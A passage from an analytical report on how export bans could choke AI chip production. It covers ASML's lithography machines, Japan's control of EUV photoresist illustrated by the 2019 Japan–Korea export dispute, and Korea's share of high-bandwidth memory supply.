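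A service ban could also cover DUV machines, and chips are useless without the layers they print. But DUV machines are simpler to maintain than EUV machines, and they last a long time. About 95% of all the machines ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. ASML has supported many of them throughout, though, even redesigning electronics that its suppliers no longer make, so this figure is weak evidence of how long they would last without that support.

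Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could switch off TSMC's EUV machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan.

### What could replace ASML's machines

Nikon's immersion machines are the closest substitute for an ASML product, but they can replace only ASML's immersion machines, which use an older method. ASML expects to have capacity for around 130 of these in 2026 and plans 30% more in 2027, so Nikon would have to expand greatly to replace it. Nikon could help the United States through a Dutch ban, but not if Japan, where it is based, had joined the ban.

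A chipmaker with enough DUV machines can avoid EUV by multi-patterning, which means splitting a fine pattern into coarser ones and printing them one after another on the same layer. The lines of the later exposures fall between those of the first. Each extra exposure adds time, cost and a chance of misalignment, and fewer good chips come off each wafer. American chip designers would also have to redesign their processors for an older kind of factory. Multi-patterning would allow some AI chip production to continue, but it could not sustain present output at anything like the present cost.

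Canon has invested for years in nanoimprint, which presses the pattern into the coating with a stamp and needs no EUV light. The stamps must carry extremely small features and survive repeated use, which Dylan describes as a still unsolved problem. Analysts do not expect the method to replace EUV for leading chips soon. Other proposals, such as writing the pattern with many electron beams, also face difficulties.

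Two American start-ups want to use particle accelerators to make the light for chip lithography. xLight is developing an EUV source for scanners like ASML's. The United States already makes the light source, so it would still need the mirrors and the rest of the scanner. Substrate is more ambitious and wants to print with X-rays on a machine of its own design. Neither was selling a production machine at the end of 2025, and new lithography methods have often worked in a laboratory years before they worked in a factory.

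ORF Middle East, a think tank, proposes that Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and India together build a rival to ASML's EUV machine, using Japanese materials, Korean factories, Emirati money and Indian engineers. The plan does not identify anyone who could make the mirrors or the light source, the two parts that make EUV so hard to copy.

### China as a test case

China has had to do without EUV machines since 2019, when the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, stopped ASML's first sale there at the last minute. Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines instead. They bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 are thought to be running in Chinese factories, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

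The Chinese companies SMIC and Huawei have used those machines and multi-patterning to make processors in the class below seven nanometres, including Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Other chipmakers use EUV to make processors in this class. Multi-patterning costs more and causes more errors, but the Indian newspaper Mint reports that some American experts believe it could still give China millions of advanced chips. China's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, partly because of shortages of foreign memory.

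China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype that year and was testing it in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. According to Mint's summary of the report, the prototype had not yet made a working chip, and the Chinese government wanted it to do so by 2028. Most experts consider that date unrealistic and think a working machine could be a decade away, but concede that China has moved faster than they expected.

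ASML's history supports the doubters. The company took five years to get from its first EUV product line to a machine for mass production, with Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer as suppliers. At that pace, China would get from a 2025 prototype to such a machine in 2030, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to move that fast without those suppliers. China's target of a single working chip in 2028 is much easier, so it could meet that target and still be years from making AI chips in quantity.

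US Commerce Secretary Lutnick has told ASML he is concerned that an EUV machine may have reached China, but Mint reported no evidence for this. Engineers could learn from taking a smuggled machine apart. It would do little for production, because one machine without ASML's support could not supply an AI industry.

China's experience is a better guide to a ban on new machines than to a ban on servicing. The United States restricts what American citizens may do for advanced Chinese factories, but ASML has continued to sell and maintain many DUV machines in China. A bill now before the US Congress would end that support. Critics quoted by IO+ doubt that this would stop China, because its chipmakers could take apart, modify and copy the machines they have. American and Taiwanese engineers could try the same with their EUV machines, but those are much harder to copy.

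The United States would have advantages that China lacks in developing a replacement: the light-source factory, ASML employees already in the country, a good chance of German help and hundreds of EUV machines already working for its suppliers. The cost of the research would not deter it. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, and Dylan cites estimates in the tens of billions of dollars for developing EUV as a whole. An American machine might be ready for mass production in five to ten years if Zeiss cooperated, but China's experience suggests it would take more than ten years if Zeiss did not.

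The years needed to build a replacement for ASML's machines matter much less if ASML keeps servicing the existing ones. A leader with 365 serviced machines could wait a long time, moving capacity from phones to AI in the meantime. Without servicing, it could lose a large part of its EUV capacity within a year or two, long before an American machine was ready. It also has more to lose than China did, because China never had EUV machines and Nvidia's leading chips cannot be made without them.

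## Japanese chip materials and the 2019 export dispute with South Korea

Japan dominates the supply of EUV resist almost as completely as ASML dominates EUV machines. Chip factories use up resist on every wafer, so a Japanese export cut-off could reduce chip output much sooner than a Dutch ban on exporting new machines.

Japan has already tried a mild version of withholding chip supplies. In July 2019, during a quarrel over wartime labour, its government made it harder for Japanese companies to sell EUV resist and two other materials to South Korea. Korean chipmakers kept working and the Korean government did not give way. This is evidence against the idea that Japan could restrain the United States, though it is weaker because Japan never stopped selling resist to South Korea.

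### What Japan supplies

Three Japanese companies, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical, hold about 90% of the world market for EUV resist, according to *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era*, an article in the Korean technology publication Digital Today. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, repeats a newspaper's figure of 95% for Japan as a whole. Both figures could be right, because Mizuho Bank also counts Fujifilm and Sumitomo Chemical among Japan's main resist makers.

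No company is close to a monopoly on EUV resist. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's annual report to investors, *統合レポート 2026* (2026), puts the company's share at 29.3% by volume in 2025, the largest of any maker. Its *Integrated Report 2024* (2025) put the company second a year earlier, with 28.0%. A chipmaker that fell out with one Japanese supplier could turn to another, but an order from the Japanese government would stop all of them from supplying it.

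Chipmakers will probably need more EUV resist. Digital Today reports that the newest manufacturing processes, called 2-nanometre, use EUV light on over 30% more layers than the previous generation. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo cites a forecast that the EUV resist market will grow by 28.2% a year until 2031, which would make it more than four times its 2025 size.

Japan is also strong in other goods that chip factories need. Hoya is the leader in mask blanks for EUV, according to Digital Today. These are the flat plates from which mask makers produce the patterned plates for lithography machines. Tokyo Electron makes the machines that spread resist on the wafer and develop it after exposure. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, put the company's share of the market for such machines for EUV at 100%, in an analysis that is now some years old. The Japanese companies Shin-Etsu and SUMCO together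 make roughly half the world's silicon wafers.

| Product | Main Japanese firms | Approximate Japanese share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV photoresist | Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR, Shin-Etsu | 90–95% |
| All photoresist | The same three, Fujifilm, Sumitomo Chemical | 70–75% |
| EUV mask blanks | Hoya | Over 90% |
| EUV coating and developing machines | Tokyo Electron | 100% (older figure) |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO | About half |

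Of these goods, EUV resist would be the most useful in a threat, because it is the only one that factories use up every day and buy almost entirely from Japan. Factories use up wafers just as fast, but companies in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea also make them. Tokyo Electron's machines, like ASML's, last for years. A chipmaker needs new mask blanks mainly when it introduces a design or replaces a worn mask, so a ban on them would delay the next chip more than the current one.

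China, the second case, depends on Japan for an older kind of resist, used with 193-nanometre light. TrendForce reports that China gets almost all of this resist from Japanese suppliers, and multi-patterning increases the amount it needs. TrendForce also relayed unconfirmed claims that Japanese companies had begun to restrict sales to China. The same report gives Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo a combined share of about 80% of the world resist market, which is hard to reconcile with the 26.1% that Tokyo Ohka Kogyo reports for itself.

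### How long a factory could last without Japanese resist

Resist is a mixture of a light-sensitive compound, a polymer and solvents, and it changes slowly in the bottle. Makers generally guarantee it for at least six months. MicroChemicals, a distributor of chip chemicals, lists shelf lives of six to nine months for several resists from Germany's Merck. None is an EUV resist, so the figures are only a rough guide. MicroChemicals also warns that makers produce some resists in large batches every four or five months, so even the newest bottle may have only three months left when a customer orders it.

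Shelf life limits how much photoresist a factory can store. If the factory uses its oldest bottles first, the most it can hold is enough to last the shelf life left after shipping and testing. For a resist that arrives two months old, that is seven months' supply if the shelf life is nine months and four if it is six. Actual stocks are usually lower, and press reports in July 2019 put those of Korean chipmakers at roughly one to three months.

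Money is not the obstacle to storing more photoresist. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo puts world sales of chip photoresist at $3.08 billion in 2025, so half a year's supply of every type for every factory in the world would cost about $1.5 billion, the price of five or six EUV machines.

Spoilage also limits how long chipmakers could stretch their stocks by prioritizing AI chips. In the earlier estimate, a year's AI chips needed only about 20 of the world's 365 EUV machines. If chipmakers saved their EUV resist for those chips, a three-month stock would be enough for more than four years, but it would go bad within months. Engineers could test old bottles and use the ones that still worked, at the risk of ruining wafers that cost far more than the resist. According to SemiAnalysis, a faulty batch of resist cost TSMC $550 million in 2019.

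A chipmaker could buy from another supplier instead, but it would first have to qualify the new material, which means testing it before using it in production. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo adapts each resist to one customer and one process through repeated trials. A substitute would have to print the same lines at the same width with the same amount of light, and then survive etching. The chipmaker would print test patterns, adjust the exposure and baking, and finally process whole wafers and test the chips. A wafer can take six months to become finished chips, so a single full trial could take that long, and the chipmaker would have to run another if it failed.

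A year is therefore a plausible time for qualifying a new EUV resist, though a chipmaker that had already tested a substitute as a backup could do it much faster. In an emergency, a chipmaker could also save time by skipping some tests and accepting more faulty chips.

If Japan stopped exporting all photoresist, factories had three months' supply, and qualifying replacements took a year, most factories would have to stop after three months, because nearly every layer of a chip needs resist. Many could not restart for another nine months. If Japan withheld only EUV resist, factories could still finish wafers that had already been through their EUV layers, so they would keep producing chips for some weeks or months longer. A Dutch ban on new chipmaking machines would take one to four years to slow AI output.

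The cut-off might reduce production of AI chips less than production of other chips. If AI chips had priority, chipmakers could make them with existing stocks of EUV resist until it spoiled, perhaps six months after the cut-off. After that, AI chips would need only about 5% of normal EUV resist production, and suppliers outside Japan make 5–10%. If chipmakers could qualify that resist within six months, AI chip production might fall only slightly, while most production of phone and computer processors stopped. The damage to the wider economy would still give the United States a powerful reason to avoid the cut-off, more so than the loss of AI chips.

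### Japanese plants in other countries

Japanese companies also make resist abroad. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo has plants in Incheon in South Korea, in Taiwan and in Oregon, and it gained one in Berlin when it bought a German company in March 2025. JSR has a joint venture in Belgium, RMQC, with the research institute IMEC, and in 2021 it bought Inpria, an American start-up that had developed a new kind of EUV resist.

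Japanese companies' plants abroad would weaken a cut-off that stopped only exports from Japan. A factory in Oregon could keep supplying American chipmakers, and the US government could press it to expand. But a plant that makes ordinary resist cannot quickly switch to EUV resist, and foreign plants may need polymers or other ingredients from Japan. The Japanese government can also influence the parent companies. A state-backed fund bought JSR in 2024, and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo reports that it has worked more closely with the authorities since Japan tightened its export rules in 2025.

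### From a court ruling to a licensing rule

Japan ruled Korea from 1910 to 1945, and Japanese companies used Korean forced labour during the Second World War. Japan maintains that a 1965 treaty settled all claims for compensation. In October and November 2018, South Korea's Supreme Court disagreed and ordered Nippon Steel and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to compensate former labourers. Japan protested, and the two governments failed to reach a compromise.

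On 1 July 2019 Japan's trade ministry announced tighter controls on exports of three materials to South Korea. They were hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use to etch and clean wafers; certain photoresists, including those for EUV lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, a heat-resistant plastic used mainly in flexible screens.

The ministry said it had found "inappropriate cases" in South Korea's handling of the materials, which also have military uses, and wanted to prevent their resale. Hydrogen fluoride, for example, can be used to make chemical weapons. Although the ministry did not present the decision as a response to the court, *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023) notes that the press linked it to the dispute over wartime labour. The timing makes that link hard to dismiss, but Japan never offered to lift the controls in return for a change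 in the rulings.

The new rule took effect on 4 July. Until then, a Japanese exporter could use a bulk licence for many shipments to South Korea. The rule required exporters to apply for an individual licence for each contract and describe the buyer, the product and the technology. Officials could take around 90 days to decide, and they could refuse.

In August Japan also removed South Korea from its list of preferred trading partners, which faced simpler export rules for a wide range of sensitive goods. South Korea removed Japan from its own list and complained to the World Trade Organization. It also announced that it would end an agreement to share military intelligence with Japan, but suspended that decision in November, shortly before the agreement was due to expire.

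Japan had already begun to approve sales by then, licensing a first shipment of resist in early August, about five weeks after the announcement. On 20 December the ministry again allowed bulk licences, valid for three years, for some resist sales. It kept the stricter rule for hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide.

The dispute ended in March 2023. South Korea's new president, Yoon Suk Yeol, proposed that a Korean foundation pay the compensation instead of the Japanese companies. Japan then lifted the controls on all three materials, and South Korea withdrew its complaint. Japan put South Korea back on its preferred list that summer.

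Japan had therefore imposed a licensing requirement, not an embargo. Korean buyers could still buy, but they faced delays and paperwork and feared refusal. Their fear was justified, because officials could have created an embargo by rejecting applications.

### How dependent South Korea was

Press reports in 2019 usually put South Korea's dependence on Japan at 94% for fluorinated polyimide, 92% for photoresist and 44% for hydrogen fluoride. Makioka and Zhang's customs figures for 2018 are lower for all three. The gap for polyimide is so large that the two sources seem to describe different products.

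| Material | Japan's share in press reports | Japan's share of the customs category, 2018 | Korean imports from Japan, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorinated polyimide | 94% | 21% | $37 million |
| Photoresist | 92% | 88% | $398 million |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 44% | 32% | $73 million |

The customs and press figures differ largely because they cover different products. The customs category that contains fluorinated polyimide also includes many other plastics, which South Korea bought from the United States, China and Germany, while the press figure covers a much narrower product. The customs code for hydrogen fluoride does not distinguish between purity levels. China's share of that category was 63%, but chip factories need far purer acid than most industrial users, and Japanese companies specialised in purifying it. The periods also differ, as most of the press figures came from early 2019.

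Even the resist category is too broad to show what Japan had controlled. Makioka and Zhang note that EUV resist and the other controlled types made up less than 1% of it by quantity. Their share by value could have been much larger. The two economists cite a price of $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram for EUV resist, while Japanese resist shipped to South Korea in 2018 averaged about $150 a kilogram. At those prices, 1% of the weight would be around a quarter of the value. At Digital Today's price of $1,800 a gallon, or about $475 a litre, 1% of the weight would be only around 3% of the value.

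South Korea spent at most $509 million on the three Japanese materials in 2018, and the real figure must have been much lower because the trade categories include goods not covered by Japan's export controls. Chips, which depend on these materials, made up about a fifth of all Korean exports. Cutting off a small amount of trade could therefore do great harm.

### What happened to the trade

To estimate the effect of the controls, Makioka and Zhang could not simply compare exports before and after July 2019, because the pandemic and swings in the chip market also affected them. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the controlled trade with changes in similar trade that the rule did not cover. Their equation, slightly simplified, is

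ln(exports) = β₁ × (Korea × hydrogen fluoride × after) + β₂ × (Korea × resist or polyimide × after) + fixed effects

Each term in brackets equals one for the trade it describes and zero for all other trade. "After" means from July 2019 onward. The fixed effects remove three influences: anything that changed a country's trade in a given month, anything that changed world demand for a product in a given month, and the usual amount of each product that each country buys. β₁ and β₂ then measure what was different about trade in the controlled materials going to South Korea.

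Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea fell by an estimated 87.9% in value (β₁ = −2.111; exports are in logarithms, so the change is e^−2.111 − 1). The quantity fell by 97.5%, so the average price per kilogram of the remaining trade rose almost fivefold. Korean buyers apparently kept buying a little of the purest acid from Japan and stopped buying the rest. The trade had not recovered when the data ended in May 2021.

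In a revised version with the same title, Makioka and Zhang (2024) report a fall of 96.8%. The revised figure covers only the first three months of the controls, whereas 87.9% is an average over nearly two years, so the two are compatible. The revision also includes a stricter statistical test. The economists repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time as if the controls had applied to some other product or country, to see how often chance alone would produce such a large change. The fall in hydrogen fluoride was well outside the normal range of these results.

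Resist and polyimide exports showed no such fall. Korean imports of Japanese resist jumped in July 2019, probably because buyers rushed to stock up, then dipped for a few months and recovered. The dispute barely affected the ordinary resist trade. The import figures are weak evidence about EUV resist, however, because a complete halt in the controlled types might not show up in the customs category if they were a small enough part of it.

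South Korea also bought more from other countries. In the revised version, the value of its resist imports from Belgium rose by 947.5% in the first three months of the controls, mostly because the price per kilogram went up. That would fit a switch from cheap resist to expensive EUV resist, and press reports confirm that Samsung began buying EUV resist from RMQC, a Belgian venture partly owned by the Japanese company JSR. Buying from RMQC allowed Samsung to avoid the Japanese licensing rule.

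According to the 2023 version, South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride rose by 281.5% from the United States and 144.2% from Taiwan. South Korea had bought only $0.6 million of the acid from the United States and $9 million from Taiwan in 2018, so increases of that size would add about $15 million, less than a quarter of what it stopped buying from Japan. The US percentage is high partly because shipments had been unusually low just before the controls. Chinese suppliers and Korean factories must have provided much of the rest.

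Some of the hydrogen fluoride that South Korea imported from the United States may have been made in Japan. Japanese exports of the acid to the United States rose by 94.6% after the controls began. Makioka and Zhang suggest that Japanese companies found new American customers, or that some of the acid was shipped on to South Korea. To stop such rerouting, a supplier would need the intermediate country's cooperation, which Japan could hardly expect if it were restricting exports to the United States.

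### Costs and gains on each side

Japan's controls have not been shown to have damaged Korean chip production. Makioka and Zhang find that South Korea exported fewer chips in the last quarter of 2019, but the world memory market was also in a slump, and they do not consider the result conclusive. No large Korean factory is known to have stopped for lack of Japanese materials.

Korean imports of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands fell by 98.6% in the first three months of Japan's export controls, and those from Germany fell by 97.4%. Makioka and Zhang suggest that chipmakers postponed purchases because they weren't sure they could get the chemicals to use with the machines. That is possible, but chipmakers also postpone purchases in a slump. The average Dutch machine cost $16.8 million, so a few late deliveries could also greatly change a quarter's total. Imports from the Netherlands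 were back to normal by 2021.

South Korea's exports of chipmaking equipment to China also rose, by 724.8% in the revised estimate. Samsung and SK hynix both have factories in China, and the economists think the companies may have moved some production there, where they could still get Japanese chemicals freely. China was also subsidising its chip industry heavily at the time, which could explain part of the increase.

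Japan gained little politically from the controls. The Korean court did not withdraw its rulings, and the Korean government retaliated. The 2023 compromise gave Japan most of what it wanted, because the Japanese companies did not have to pay. But it came almost four years after the controls began. The Korean president who offered it had campaigned on better relations with Japan, and both countries were more worried about North Korea and China. Offering to end the controls may have helped Japan in those talks, but it probably did not decide the outcome.

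The costs to Japan fell mainly on makers of the material that was easiest to replace. Makioka and Zhang collected financial accounts from four Japanese chemical companies, including the hydrogen fluoride maker Morita Chemical. Sales at the parent companies fell by 2.6%, 2.3% and 10.3% in successive years after 2018, about 15% in all. Average sales at their subsidiaries in South Korea were 55.7% higher in 2019–2021 than in 2016–2018, because the companies moved production closer to their customers. Four companies are too few for firm conclusions, and other factors besides the export controls affected their sales. Japan's total production of hydrogen fluoride showed no clear decline.

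Resist makers seem to have avoided such losses. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's sales rose by 23.8% in 2024 and 17.9% in 2025, helped by demand for AI chips, and it still sells resist in South Korea.

To reduce this dependence, the Korean government named 100 strategic products in August 2019, including the three materials, and planned to invest 7.8 trillion won in them over seven years. The planned investment was about thirteen times what South Korea had paid Japan in 2018 for everything in the three customs categories. A year later, the government extended the list to 338 products.

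Korean companies made quick progress on hydrogen fluoride. In January 2020, six months after the controls began, the trade ministry announced that the Korean company Soulbrain could make very pure acid in large quantities, and Samsung began using Korean acid in part of its production. Investment by four Korean chemical companies roughly tripled between 2019 and 2020. One of them, ENF Technology, had previously imported its hydrogen fluoride from Morita.

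South Korea has taken much longer to develop its own EUV materials. Digital Today reports that the country now makes more of its ordinary materials but becomes dependent on Japan again with each new generation of chips. Samsung has been evaluating EUV mask blanks from a Korean company, SNS Tech, and Dongjin Semichem is still developing EUV resists. People in the industry told Digital Today that chipmakers still struggle to get enough working chips from the most advanced EUV machines without Japanese materials.

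### A failed threat or an untried one

Makioka and Zhang conclude that export controls by a single country have limited effect today, because companies can change suppliers and move production. The hydrogen fluoride results support this conclusion. Japan lost most of a market, its customers found other suppliers, and South Korea built an industry it might not otherwise have.

That conclusion is less convincing for EUV resist, which Japan continued to license and Samsung could also buy in Belgium. EUV production was only just beginning in 2019, so Samsung needed little of the resist, and a small plant in Belgium could help a good deal. TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix now depend on EUV for their leading chips, so a refusal to sell the resist would do far more damage today. South Korea's experience does not show how they would cope, because no chipmaker had to do without EUV resist during the dispute.

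The dispute also lacked some of the conditions that, according to Drezner's summary of the research, are associated with successful sanctions. Japan denied that it was trying to change the rulings, so its demand was never clear, and South Korea could not be sure that a concession would end the controls. To concede, the Korean government would also have had to overrule or work around its highest court on an issue that mattered greatly to Korean voters.

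South Korea's response after July 2019 is still good evidence of how a buyer reacts to the threat of a cut-off. It began paying for substitutes within weeks, even though Japan was still approving sales. The United States could do the same with more money, and it already has Inpria's laboratories and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's Oregon plant. But South Korea still buys most of its EUV resist from Japan, despite having had seven years, generous subsidies and two of the world's largest chipmakers as customers.

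## What a halt in Korean high-bandwidth memory would do

South Korea was the buyer in the 2019 dispute, but it is the main supplier of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which AI accelerators need. If it stopped exporting HBM, accelerator output would probably collapse within three months, though factories could still make phones and ordinary computers. Micron, the only other large maker, is American, but its HBM comes from Taiwan and Japan. The threat is weakest politically, because the South Korean government has tied itself closely to the American AI industry and uses that position to ask for better terms.

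### Why an accelerator needs HBM

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the accelerator has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from memory. A stack of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, has 2,048 data lines. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix has won two-thirds of Nvidia's next-gen high-bandwidth memory orders* (2026) gives the standard speed as 8 gigabits a second per line, which comes to about 2 terabytes a second per stack. A common DDR5 module, the memory in an ordinary server, delivers about a fortieth of that.

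Nvidia's newest accelerator, Rubin, has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which could deliver 240 gigabytes of weights in 15 milliseconds. Eight DDR5 modules would take about 0.6 seconds, and the processor would be idle for nearly all of that time. Nvidia's older H100 has five stacks, and AMD's MI455X has twelve.

A packaging plant cannot finish an accelerator without the memory stacks, and a data centre cannot add them later, because the wiring that joins them to the processor is far too fine for a socket. TSMC could still make and store processors during a cut-off, then package them as fast as its lines allowed once the memory returned. A short cut-off would therefore delay some accelerators but not prevent them.

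The chips in a stack are DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Thousands of copper-filled holes in the chips serve as the vertical wires. The chips sit on a base die, which links them to the processor. Samsung and Micron put a film between the chips and press each one down with heat. SK hynix melts the solder joints of the whole stack in an oven and fills the gaps with liquid resin. A Rubin accelerator has eight stacks of twelve memory chips, or 96 chips in total.

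One bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer of a twelve-chip stack succeeds 99% of the time, 89% of the stacks work, but at 95% only 54% do. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada argues that a rival therefore can't start making HBM just by buying equipment, because makers learn how to get enough working stacks by producing successive generations.

### Market shares and the 2026 shortage

Samsung and SK hynix have been taking orders from each other, but their combined share has stayed at around 80%.

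| Period and measure | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron | Both Korean firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026, revenue | 58% | 21% | 21% | 79% |
| Second quarter of 2026, revenue | 50% | 33% | 18% | 83% |
| 2026 forecast, bits | Nearly 50% | About 30% | About 20% | About 80% |
| 2027 forecast, bits | 39% | 41% | About 20% | 80% |

The quarterly figures come from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*. Those for the second quarter add up to 101% because of rounding. The 2026 forecast is TrendForce's, as reported in Comptoir Hardware's *Trois fournisseurs, un gâteau HBM* (2026). The 2027 forecast is from the bank UBS, which gives market shares for only the two Korean companies.

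In January, industry sources expected SK hynix to supply about two-thirds of Nvidia's HBM4, but trouble with the memory's data signals then delayed customer approval. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with HBM sales of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. Bernstein inferred this from regional export statistics, so the ranking is uncertain. Buyers can evidently move orders between suppliers within months if the second supplier has the capacity, but Micron has much less capacity than Samsung.

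Memory is also very scarce. SK hynix told investors on 28 October that customers were requesting more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, according to 이 in *SK하이닉스 "HBM 적층 단수 하향, 주문이 공급 2배 상회 영향*. Some customers were asking for shorter stacks so that the available memory would go into more accelerators. The brokerage KB Securities estimates that the two Korean companies hold less than ten days' worth of memory, Kim reports in *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns*. Both SK hynix and KB have an interest in making memory look scarce, since SK hynix was reassuring its shareholders and KB was recommending the shares.

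Memory prices have risen sharply. Counterpoint Research found that world DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, although makers shipped only about 4% more memory. 조 reports in *D램 시장 1년 새 5배 성장…삼성전자 1위 수성* that the next large factories will not open until 2028.

The shortage could still end sooner. In The Korea Times' *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse* (2026), the American chip analyst Jim Handy says he expects AI companies to cut their spending and memory prices to collapse, without giving a date. A collapse would weaken any Korean threat, because buyers could build up stocks cheaply and Micron would have idle production lines that it could switch to HBM.

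### How many accelerators Micron's memory could complete

The following estimate of a complete halt in Korean HBM exports rests on five assumptions:

- Micron makes 20% of the world's HBM, measured in bits, and at first keeps its output unchanged.
- Each accelerator needs as much HBM as its designer planned.
- Any accelerator can use Micron's stacks. This is generous, because designers must test each supplier's memory with each processor. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did say in June that all three makers had qualified to supply HBM4, as 김, in *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중*, reports.
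- Accelerator makers and packaging plants hold four to eight weeks' worth of stacks. This is a guess. The Korean makers' own stocks would not help, because they would be stuck in South Korea.
- The ban covers every destination, so Korean stacks cannot reach American companies through another country.

Micron would meet a fifth of each week's needs, and buyers would take the rest from stock, so four weeks' stock would last five weeks (4 ÷ 0.8) and eight weeks' stock would last ten. Once the stock ran out, output would fall to 20% of the planned level. Over the first year, accelerator makers would make 28% of their planned output with the smaller stock and 35% with the larger.

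American buyers would do somewhat better than in a halt to all buyers if South Korea refused only them and Micron sold them everything it made. If the United States takes 72% of new AI compute, as Epoch AI estimates, Micron's 20% share of high-bandwidth memory would cover about 28% of American needs.

If only 28–35% of the planned additions were made, the world's stock of AI compute would still grow by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 in the year, compared with 2.2 in Europe 2031. The government with the most to lose could also direct the remaining accelerators to its leading AI companies, so the shortage would affect them less than it affected everyone else.

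Micron could make more HBM by diverting lines that produce ordinary DRAM. How much more depends on how many of its wafers already go into HBM, which can be estimated from its sales. Bernstein's figures for the Korean companies and a 20% share for Micron imply that Micron sold about $4 billion of HBM in the third quarter. 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, reports that TrendForce puts Micron's total DRAM revenue at $39.75 billion, so HBM would be about a tenth of the total.

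KB Securities estimates that HBM4 needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM. If Micron charges the same per bit for both, HBM accounts for a tenth of its bits and a quarter of its wafers. If HBM sells for twice as much per bit, it accounts for about a seventh of the wafers, and switching conventional DRAM lines to HBM has a larger effect.

| Ordinary DRAM wafers moved to HBM | Accelerators completed, equal price per bit | Accelerators completed, HBM at twice the price |
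|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 26% | 32% |
| 25% | 35% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |

The extra memory would take time to arrive. HBM needs memory chips made with holes for vertical wires, so Micron would have to start new wafers instead of stacking chips it had already made. It would also need more machines for stacking and testing. If Micron moved a quarter of its ordinary wafers to HBM and the first extra stacks arrived after six months, accelerator makers with four weeks' stock would complete 35% to 43% of their first-year plan, up from 28%. Six months may be optimistic, because Micron's new packaging plant in Singapore will not add to its HBM capacity until the first half of 2027.

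Diverting those wafers would leave less memory for phones, PCs and servers, unless the Korean companies filled the gap. If the ban covered only HBM, they could switch their idle HBM lines to ordinary DRAM. This would reduce the harm to other industries, making it easier for Micron to concentrate on HBM.

A halt in HBM supplies would therefore affect AI output sooner than a Dutch ban on new machines and do less harm to other industries than a Japanese ban on photoresist.

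### Where Micron makes its HBM

Micron, the American alternative to Korean memory, depends on factories abroad. It makes the memory chips for its HBM in Taiwan and in Hiroshima, Japan, and has stacked them mainly in Taiwan. If Japan joined South Korea in a cut-off, it could restrict exports from Hiroshima even though the plant's owner is American. Micron would still have its factories in Taiwan, which depends on the United States for its security and would have little reason to help the countries withholding supplies.

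Micron's next additions to capacity are also in Asia. Besides the plant in Singapore, it expects to ship memory from a new site at Tongluo in Taiwan from the middle of 2027. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told investors in June that he wanted Micron's share of HBM to be close to its share of DRAM, which was then 22.4%. A rise in its HBM share from 20% to 22% would hardly change the effect of a Korean halt.

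Production in the United States is further off. Micron said in December 2025 that it expected the first wafers from its new factory in Idaho in mid-2027. Those wafers would take months to become finished chips, and Micron would still have to stack them and get customers' approval before they could replace Korean HBM. Micron began building another factory in New York in January 2026 but does not expect it to produce memory until about 2030.

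Commerce Secretary Lutnick said at the New York ceremony that memory makers could either produce in the United States or pay a 100% tariff, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *U.S. pressures memory makers with tariff threat* (2026). Neither Samsung nor SK hynix has a memory factory in the United States. Samsung is spending $37 billion on a plant in Texas, but the plant will make processors for other companies. SK hynix is spending $3.87 billion on a packaging plant in Indiana, where it aims to start production in the second half of 2028.

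The Indiana plant will stack HBM in the United States, but it will need memory chips from South Korea. If South Korea banned only the export of finished stacks, the plant could keep working. If the ban also covered memory chips, the plant would stop once it had used up its stock. Only a complete memory factory in the United States would end this dependence, and Korean industry figures are wary of building one. 장, 민 and 곽 (2026), in *美, AI 독주 의도… 반도체 관세, 실리 챙기고 기술 유출 경계*, quote several who fear that large American investments would move skilled workers, suppliers and trade secrets out of South Korea.

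### Using less HBM, or buying it from China

Some accelerators could work with less memory. If makers used eight chips per stack instead of twelve, Micron's chips would fill 50% more stacks, and makers could complete 30% of planned accelerators instead of 20%. Each accelerator would have a third less memory, so companies would need more of them to run the largest models. SK hynix says that larger chips will make up for much of this loss in the next generation, HBM4E. Micron would also need more base dies and testing capacity, because every stack requires a base die and testing regardless of its height.

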